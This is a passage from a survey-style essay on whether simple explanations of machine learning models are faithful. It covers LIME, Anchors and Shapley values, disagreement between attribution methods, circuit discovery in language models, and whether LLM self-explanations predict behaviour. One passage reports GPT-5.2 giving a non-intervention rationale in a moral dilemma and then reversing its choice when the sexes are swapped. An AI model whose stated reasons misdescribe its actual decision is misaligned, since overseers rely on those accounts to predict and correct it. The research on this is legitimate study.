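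Summaries of a model's performance can also leave out patterns. A model described as equally accurate for all races may be so by one measure but not by another. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 models at two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in diagnostic AUC in any of them. But when the same decision threshold was used for all patients, 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other had significantly higher false-positive rates for patients of one race. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within each group, so it doesn't show that one group's scores are higher overall.

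### Collections of special-case rules

A model can also appear to follow one general rule while it combines many narrow ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that computes the answer. When they replaced everything outside Llama3-8B's circuit with average values, the correct answer kept 96% of its score. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

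Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. Suppose four neurons each raise the scores of one group of numbers: those from 150 to 180, those from 140 to 160, even numbers, and those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, the correct answer, is in all four groups. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

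Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the relevant prompts correctly because each answer depends on several rules. Prompts that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules.

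"The model subtracts" is a short general explanation that is usually right, but it doesn't let us predict which answers will be wrong. A list of 3,200 neurons might help us predict them better, but this is uncertain because the researchers searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They also chose the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model.

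Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a much shorter explanation of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Adding 38 to 27 amounts to moving 38 steps further around each circle, as on a clock dial. The position on the ten-step circle moves from 7 to 5, and the position on the hundred-step circle moves from 27 to 65.

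When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from this description, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The short description leaves out whatever accounts for the remaining performance. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they concede that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

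The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits that process one digit at a time. A neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 carries information about the last digit, and one that responds to results from 200 to 290 carries information about the higher digits. The evidence is a small exploratory analysis, but if it holds up, an explanation in terms of digits could replace many separate rules. The basic finding that some neurons are specialised seems less controversial, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from it to examine whether the same neurons work on symbols, text and code.

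### Noise and shortcuts

A defender of short explanations can object that some of the omitted patterns don't belong in them. An interaction may have appeared in the training data by chance, or a cue may be a shortcut, such as a scanner setting that happens to correlate with a disease. An explanation without such patterns may well describe the world better, just as the constant 0.2 predicts better than the old patient model if the interaction between A and B arose by chance.

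But the constant describes the model worse. A patient with A alone still gets a prediction of 0.3, and a doctor who has only the constant can't tell why the model flagged that patient. Leaving out a shortcut is riskier, because the shortcut determines where the model will fail. The well-known model that treated asthma as protective in pneumonia patients would have looked sounder if its explanation had left out that rule.

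It is also hard to tell in advance which patterns are spurious. The ultrasound models failed at other institutions, which suggests they relied on a shortcut. The chest X-ray models succeeded at other hospitals but could still have relied on one, since hospitals may have the same equipment and habits.

If developers know a pattern is spurious, they can remove it from the model, not just from the explanation. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs before training. On images from the other source, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis stayed at about 0.74.

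## Do explanations of single predictions solve the problem?

Explaining one prediction at a time eases the conflict between simplicity and fidelity but doesn't remove it. An explanation that only has to fit one patient and a few similar ones can be short and accurate, but it rarely shows which other patients count as similar. Popular methods also often give different reasons for the same prediction. A compromise is to divide the inputs into a few regions and explain each one simply. This works well on some models but can still miss rare groups.

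The earlier patient model in which half of all patients have A but only 3% have B shows how the methods differ. Suppose a doctor asks why the model predicts a risk of 0.3 for a patient with only A. The prediction would fall to 0.1 if the patient either lost A or gained B, and a good explanation should convey both facts.

### LIME, Anchors and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one case. It has four steps:

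1. Describe the case by parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or a patient's features.
2. Create many variants by removing or changing some of these parts at random, and run the model f on each variant.
3. Give each variant z a weight that falls with its distance D from the case x. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
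4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted outputs, using at most K of the parts.

LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the variants z

The sum measures how poorly g matches the complex model near the case, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity if it uses more.

An explanation of one case can expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out posts. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

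Anchors, which the same three researchers published in 2018, produces a rule instead of a list of weights. Each rule comes with its coverage and its precision. Precision is how often the model gives the same answer when the rule's conditions hold and everything else varies. The algorithm adds conditions until the estimated precision passes a threshold, often 95%, and selects for high coverage. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes this as a balance between faithfulness and coverage.

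SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley values described in the previous section. For a model with p features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/p) · Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)] / C(p−1, |S|), summed over all sets S of the other features

Here v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the data. C(p−1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. With 20 features, each score requires 524,288 comparisons, so software usually estimates the score from a sample of them.

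For the patient with A alone, the methods give these explanations. Anchors needs a yes/no output, so "high" means a risk above 0.2.

| Method | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | A adds 0.20, and the absence of B adds 0.16 |
| LIME, all patients weighted equally | A adds 0.19, and the absence of B adds nothing |
| Anchors | Patients with A are at high risk (precision 97%, coverage 50%) |
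| Shapley values | A adds 0.097, and the absence of B adds 0.003 |

The narrow version of LIME divides a variant's weight by ten for each changed feature. Only this version shows that B matters to the prediction for the patient. The others average over patients who hardly ever have B, so they leave out the same rare interaction as a short general explanation would.

These methods are no longer new, but they are still widely used, according to *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026). Much recent research on local explanation starts from the faults of these methods.

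### What a smaller neighbourhood gains and loses

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, tested whether narrower coverage helps in practice, as theory suggests it should. They drew spheres of different sizes around a case, sampled 2,000 points evenly inside each, and fitted a simple surrogate to the black box's outputs at those points.

One black box was a neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. A surrogate with a straight boundary fitted it better as the sphere shrank, until the two smallest spheres gave nearly the same result. Another network was trained on points arranged in circles, and its surrogates were decision trees with no size limit. These trees were accurate at every radius and became smaller as the sphere shrank. On diabetes data, smaller spheres generally made the surrogates more accurate without requiring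 more features. Reducing coverage therefore improved the trade-off between fidelity and complexity. Most of the datasets were toy examples, so the size of the gain on real models is uncertain.

In the same experiments, one feature of the crescents had a positive coefficient in the largest sphere and a negative one in the smaller spheres. Someone who asks whether this feature raises the score therefore gets opposite answers depending on the radius, and nothing in the data determines the right radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend examining a range of radii, which is sensible but makes the explanation longer. Amoukou and Brunel cite a proof that LIME's weight for an important feature can fall to zero when a setting changes, as happens to B in the table.

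Coverage also shrinks quickly when there are many features, as in the earlier ten-feature example. Halving the radius of a ten-dimensional sphere divides its volume by 1,024.

A reader may also apply a local reason to a case outside its range. For a patient with B alone, the narrow LIME surrogate predicts a risk of −0.06, while the model's output is 0.3. A reader couldn't detect this error from the two weights. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter locally may not matter globally, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the surrogate's faithfulness. Users could then see how well the surrogate fits the variants, but not where it stops fitting.

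A rule from Anchors is safer because its conditions state when it applies. But the 3% of cases in which the rule fails may not be spread at random. In the example, they are exactly the patients with both features, so a doctor who assumes the rule has a 97% chance of being right for each patient with A will be wrong about every patient who has both.

### Different reasons for the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use local explanations for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One data scientist described a loan refusal where the applicant's bankruptcy appeared as a reason to refuse under one method and a reason not to refuse under another.

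The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models trained with four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on images, where they shared 95% of their most important patches. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two methods that score single pixels, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001.

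Some of the figures showing milder disagreement are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Krishna and colleagues compared the methods' top five features out of the seven in COMPAS. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the overlap can't fall below 60%, even if the methods have nothing in common.

The data scientists had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study with about two dozen participants, 86% of the responses showed that the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

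Two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong. The narrow LIME weights in the table estimate how the prediction would change if the patient's features changed slightly. The Shapley values divide among the features the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements to differences in how the methods treat interactions and correlated features. The methods agree when the model has no interactions and its features are independent.

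*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This lets developers control how much disagreement remains, but it changes the model. Agreement alone is also weak evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods that gave every feature a score of zero would agree perfectly.

### What attribution scores cannot show

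Many users read a feature's score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail badly for any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a baseline, which is a reference set of inputs.
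- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

The main theorem rests on two assumptions. The first, about the data, is that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second, about the models, is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and the methods describe linear models correctly.

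Suppose a user wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls with blood pressure near a patient's value, and has only the scores to go on. Call the user's success rate on rising models the sensitivity and the success rate on falling models the specificity, each measured on the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem then gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A feature's score is no better than a coin toss for telling whether the model's prediction rises or falls with that feature near the patient's value. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose the feature is blood pressure, and two models both predict 0.3 for the patient and average 0.3 over the baseline. Both give blood pressure a score of zero, even if one model's prediction rises with blood pressure near the patient's value and the other's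 falls. Changing a model's predictions far from the patient's value can produce any score without changing its predictions nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of features.

Like the results on random functions, this theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether the scores showed the direction of the change, and whether they showed which features the output was sensitive to. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure only the slope at the case, sometimes did much better on tables. On images every method did about as well as guessing,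 although that test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features, but the same problem occurs in the patient model. For the patient with A alone, the absence of B scores only 0.003, yet gaining B would lower the patient's risk by 0.2.

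Running the model on the patient with B added is a more reliable way to find out what it would predict if the patient had B. This takes one evaluation and no explanation method. Vaguer questions take more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a model's reaction to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Direct tests therefore work best for someone who already knows what to ask, since a doctor who had never suspected an interaction with B would have no reason to try adding it.

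### One simple explanation per region

In the patient model, splitting patients by B gives two exact rules, one for patients in whom A raises the risk and one for patients in whom A lowers it. Together the rules cover every patient, and each has a clear boundary.

GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, searches for such splits automatically. It grows a small decision tree over the inputs and chooses the splits that leave the least disagreement between two explanations within each resulting region. For example, one explanation can show how each case's prediction changes as a feature varies, and the other can show the average of these changes across the region. The two match only if the feature has the same effect on every case, so low disagreement means that an additive explanation fits the region well.

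Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on models that predict hourly bike rentals from the time and the weather. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table gives the share of the original disagreement that remained on test data.

| Model | Two regions | Up to four regions | Up to eight regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
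| Gradient-boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |

In a similar test where correlated features caused the disagreement, 11% to 16% of the disagreement remained with up to eight regions. These are large reductions for so few splits, but they come from one data set with ten features. Herbinger and colleagues also warn that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes gradually, the tree may need many regions. Allowing pairwise interactions within each region reduces the number of regions but makes each explanation more complex.

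The boundaries of the regions can also be somewhat arbitrary. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that a method of this kind may split on either of two strongly correlated features. A reader could then mistake a merely correlated feature for the one that changes the model's behaviour.

Amoukou and Brunel find regions with a different method, R-LOCO. It measures how much the prediction error for each case grows when a model lacks a given feature, then groups cases with similar results and gives each case the average importance scores of its group. They tested it on artificial functions that switch between formulas. One function adds X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is negative, and X₃ and X₄ when it is positive. The table gives the share of the top-ranked features that the active formula used, excluding features that control the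 switch.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Shapley values give credit even to the inactive formula. If X₆ is negative, X₃ has no effect on the prediction. But half of the orders reveal X₃ before X₆, and at that point the formula that uses X₃ still has a 50% chance of applying. X₃'s score is therefore a quarter of its value, while X₁'s score is three quarters of its own value.

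These fractions make the 41% for Shapley values hard to believe. The features in the experiment were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so exact Shapley values should pick the right features about 80% of the time. Something else in the experiment must have lowered the result, so R-LOCO's advantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

R-LOCO also fails to detect the kind of interaction in the original patient example, where A and B were equally common. Leaving out either feature changes every prediction by 0.1, so all patients have the same importance scores and fall into one group. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the direction of the change to the scores. This doesn't separate patients with B from those without it, because the change is +0.1 for patients with only A and for patients with only B.

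### Merging local explanations

Another option is to combine many local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of cases whose LIME explanations together represent the model without repeating one another. Other researchers group cases with similar local explanations, although Herbinger and colleagues point out that these groups are often hard to describe. The explanations may also contain too little information to form useful groups. In a test on diabetes data, Amoukou and Brunel grouped cases by their Shapley values and averaged the values within each group. The averages were no better than the original values for identifying the important features.

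Merging can also bring back the faults of a short general explanation. In the patient model with a rare B, Anchors could produce one rule that patients with A are at high risk and another that patients without A are at low risk. Each rule has a precision of 97%, and together they cover everyone. The merged explanation is short and usually right, but it is wrong for every patient with B.

A split on B would avoid this, but only if the method can find it. By default, GRANITE requires at least 20 cases in each region, and Herbinger and colleagues ran it on 1,000 cases. In a sample of that size, about 30 patients would have B, which is just enough. If only 1% of patients had B, there would be about 10, too few to form a region.

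## Does an explanation that fits the tested cases hold for new ones?

An explanation that fits the tested cases often fails on new ones. A simplified network can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs but go wrong on new ones, and a circuit that explains one version of a task often fails on another version. Some explanations do help predict what a model will do on new inputs, mostly when the new case is close to the explained one or the prediction is coarse.

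### Why safety calls for knowledge of the whole system

Nobody can test a model on every input it will receive, so its users have to predict how it will behave on untested ones. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that most explanation methods don't help with this. They call current practice "divide and conquer", in which researchers pick the best method for one question in one context. LIME may help someone compare two classifiers, and another method may tell a loan applicant what to change. Each answer can be right, but together they don't explain how the model works, so they don't help users predict what it will do in a new context.

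One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A local explanation could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding gives us reason to expect similar errors with other written labels. The same weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

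Kästner and Crook therefore want "holistic" explanations, which describe a network's working parts and how they interact. A general explanation in the usual sense doesn't have to do this. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows the average effect of one feature over all inputs. In the original patient example, the plot for A would be a flat line, although A changes every patient's risk.

Work by Chris Olah and his colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1 has been cited as evidence that holistic explanations are possible. Olah's team found a circuit that detects curves. It has more than 50,000 parameters, but one sentence can describe how it works. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones join these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones join those into full curves. One member of the team then built a circuit by hand from this description, and it responded to images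 much as the original did. The explanation is short and deep, but it accounts for only one function in the network's first five layers.

Kästner and Crook concede that such research takes more time, money and skill than running a standard method, and that it may be worth doing only when the stakes are high. They answer the objection that researchers can't keep up with new models by saying that findings about one language model may well transfer to others. Later results make this look optimistic, because many explanations don't transfer even between two versions of a task within a single model.

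### Simplified networks that go wrong on new inputs

A description of a network's internals also comes from a limited set of inputs, and it may not hold outside that set. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most 10 (no more than 10 brackets open at once). They then tested whether the transformers could close each bracket with the right type.

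The trained network works in two steps. The first layer calculates the nesting depth at each position. The second layer looks back for the most recent unclosed bracket at the current depth, by comparing lists of 32 numbers that represent the positions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- Dimension reduction keeps only the few directions in these lists that account for most of the variation in 1,000 training strings.
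- Clustering replaces each list with the nearest of a few typical lists from the same strings.
- One-hot attention makes the layer use only the best-matching position, whereas the original gives some weight to others as well.

With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of test cases whose bracket structure (the order of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types) had appeared in training. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it.

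The simplified versions seem to track whether the depth is odd or even but represent the exact depth imprecisely. In the string "( { {", the next bracket to close is the second "{", at depth 3. A network that tracks only whether the depth is odd or even can't distinguish this bracket from the "(" at depth 1, and may close the wrong one. In strings that never go deeper than 2, odd or even is enough. Friedman and colleagues found errors of this kind on unseen structures, where the simplified networks tended to attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions.

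The number of possible structures is so large that almost every new string from the training distribution has an unseen one. Friedman and colleagues also tested such strings, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. The test on familiar structures was unusual because its strings were much shorter than most of the training data. The simplified network therefore fails even on ordinary new inputs, and an analyst who tested it only on familiar structures would not notice.

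On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time. A version reduced to eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The original may represent these depths along directions that hardly vary in shallower strings, which the reduction would discard.

One-hot attention matched the original network on every other test but slightly outperformed it at greater depth. At that depth, the original sometimes finds the right bracket but gives so much weight to others that its prediction is wrong. One-hot attention corrects this mistake by ignoring the other brackets. An analyst who relied on it would therefore overestimate the network, whereas dimension reduction would lead them to underestimate it.

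The researchers repeated the dimension-reduction test on larger transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head (a unit that draws on earlier text) at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. With 16 of its 64 dimensions left, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

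These networks are tiny by current standards, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger or different errors. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on size. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that if an explanation is wrong about some rare kind of input, a modest shift towards such inputs can expose the error while the model itself performs as well as before. In the patient model with a rare B, for example, the main-effects summary's average error would rise from about 0.01 to 0.10 if half the patients had B.

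Fitting the explanation to more varied data would help in some cases. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature that matters for new inputs can account for so little variation that the reduction drops it. The analyst would also need to know what the new inputs will look like.

### Circuits that explain only one version of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits carry over in three full language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four tasks:

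- names: complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
- boxes: read which object is in which box, then name the object in one of them
- addition
- sequences: continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt

To find a circuit, an algorithm scores how much each connection in the network contributes to the right answer on each example. It then averages each connection's scores across examples and keeps the top 5% of connections. To measure the circuit's fidelity, the researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different prompt and check how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. A score of 1 means the preference is as strong as in the full model, and 0 means none of it remains.

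Rai and colleagues wrote variants of the four tasks, 32 in all, that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, the names task could involve two people or three. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from each related variant. They counted a circuit as having failed on a related variant if its fidelity there was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

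| Task | Carried over both ways | One way | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 3 pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs carried over in both directions. The totals mostly reflect the boxes task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. The test counts small shortfalls as well as large ones, and some were very large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in the prompt had a fidelity of 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The further apart the two objects were, the fewer connections their circuits shared.

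A circuit found for one variant of a task can work for another, but not the reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. The harder variant may need everything that the easier one needs and more. Or the variants may use different mechanisms that share some parts, much as different sums rely on different arithmetic heuristics.

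A circuit can have a high fidelity score whether it contains one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts and boxes prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Circuit found on | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly two mechanisms side by side, although it looks like a single general one. Of its connections, 28% belong to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit and 2% to neither. Averaging the scores causes this, because a connection that matters a lot for half of the examples still ranks high overall. The fidelity test doesn't catch this because it penalises a circuit for missing connections that a prompt needs, but not for including extra ones.

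These percentages also suggest that a 5% circuit has many more connections than the task requires. If the circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections but does just as well on addition.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Their method records which connections matter for each example, groups examples with similar records, then runs the usual algorithm on each group. In all three mixtures of tasks they tested, every group contained examples of only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit carried over. However, the new circuits clearly explained different variants in only four of those pairs, and circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also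 supplied the number of variants in each of these mixtures, which an analyst wouldn't normally know.

Using several circuits instead of one makes an explanation longer, and the user needs to know which circuit applies to a new prompt. GRANITE finds regions with boundaries that a reader can check, such as whether a day is a working day. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

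The size of a circuit's components affects how well the circuit carries over to new examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, with circuits made of single neurons. The large-component circuits were consistent across examples of a task but weren't specific to it, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits were more specific to their task but much less consistent across its examples.

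Choosing the circuit with the best fidelity score isn't a reliable solution. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits. In one collection, the circuit with the higher score did worse on held-out prompts in 24% of comparisons. With a different way of replacing the rest of the network's activity, the figure was 46%. Selecting for stability may work better. *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves unstable parts out of circuits for image models. When researchers repeated the search on altered sets of images, these circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones.

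### Explanations that help with new inputs

An explanation that doesn't always hold for new inputs can still be useful if users can tell when it fails. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They start with a known mechanism, such as how a model decides whether an item's price is between two limits, and locate the part of the network that stores an intermediate result. Given a new prompt, they copy its stored result into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt, it probably used the known mechanism for that prompt, so they predict that the answer is correct.

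Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks, changing details of the inputs such as the currency symbol or the language of the names. Their method predicted which of the model's answers were correct better than methods that used the model's own confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their role. Its average AUC on the changed inputs was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. But it works only for tasks whose mechanism is already at least partly known.

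Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made a coarser prediction about which of two rules a network would follow. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for new strings such as "))((", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong. In some networks, attention heads tracked nesting errors even on strings like those in training, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones.

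However, when the researchers switched off such heads, they found that some had been pushing the network away from the nesting rule. The heads were good predictors of the network's behavior but didn't always help produce it. A correct prediction on new inputs therefore doesn't prove that an explanation describes the mechanism.

A few of the networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule they did not apply to familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule is left over from early training and that the networks later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. An explanation fitted to the networks' answers on familiar strings would miss the rule, no matter how closely it matched those answers.

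Language models can also explain their own answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these explanations help an observer predict the model's next answer. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of yes/no or either/or questions. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. In most pairs, the second question described a real case from the same data set that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models, acting as observers, saw the first question and answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it.

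Without explanations, the observers were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. Explanations raised this by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, the explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, or 36.5%. The lowest share of the possible gain for any model was 11%.

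An observer might benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit in every family, perhaps because different models reason alike about these cases.

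Part of the benefit also came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12.

The explanations improved predictions on average, but not in every case. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation, although they might have done so without it too. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The normalised gain was 43% on diabetes questions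 but 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

The study covers only choices between two answers, mostly about cases that a short table can describe. Its observers were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also improved people's predictions, though the size of the benefit depended on how they constructed the new questions. Distance from the original case also matters. The normalised gain for Qwen3-32B shrank when Mayne and colleagues let the second case differ from the first in up to three features, and shrank again when they allowed up to five.

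## How much accuracy is lost when a simple model replaces a complex one?

On tables of meaningful features, such as age and blood pressure, a well-chosen simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one. On raw images, where single pixels mean nothing, a simple model can lose more accuracy. A simple model that replaces the complex one is its own exact explanation, so any loss is in its predictions and not in how faithfully the explanation matches the model. Researchers have disagreed about the size of that loss for 25 years, partly because the two sides mean different things by "simple".

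### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, a problem he named the Occam dilemma. He had helped create CART, an algorithm that grows a single readable decision tree, and he gave such trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He had also invented the random forest, which averages many trees. It usually predicts better than a single tree, but nobody can read it. Breiman thought that imposing simple formulas on data from complex systems, such as medical or financial data, loses information.

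The best model in a restricted class can't be more accurate than the best model in a wider class that contains it. With unlimited data, restricting the choice to simple models can therefore only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged. With limited data, the restriction can also improve accuracy, because a flexible algorithm fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

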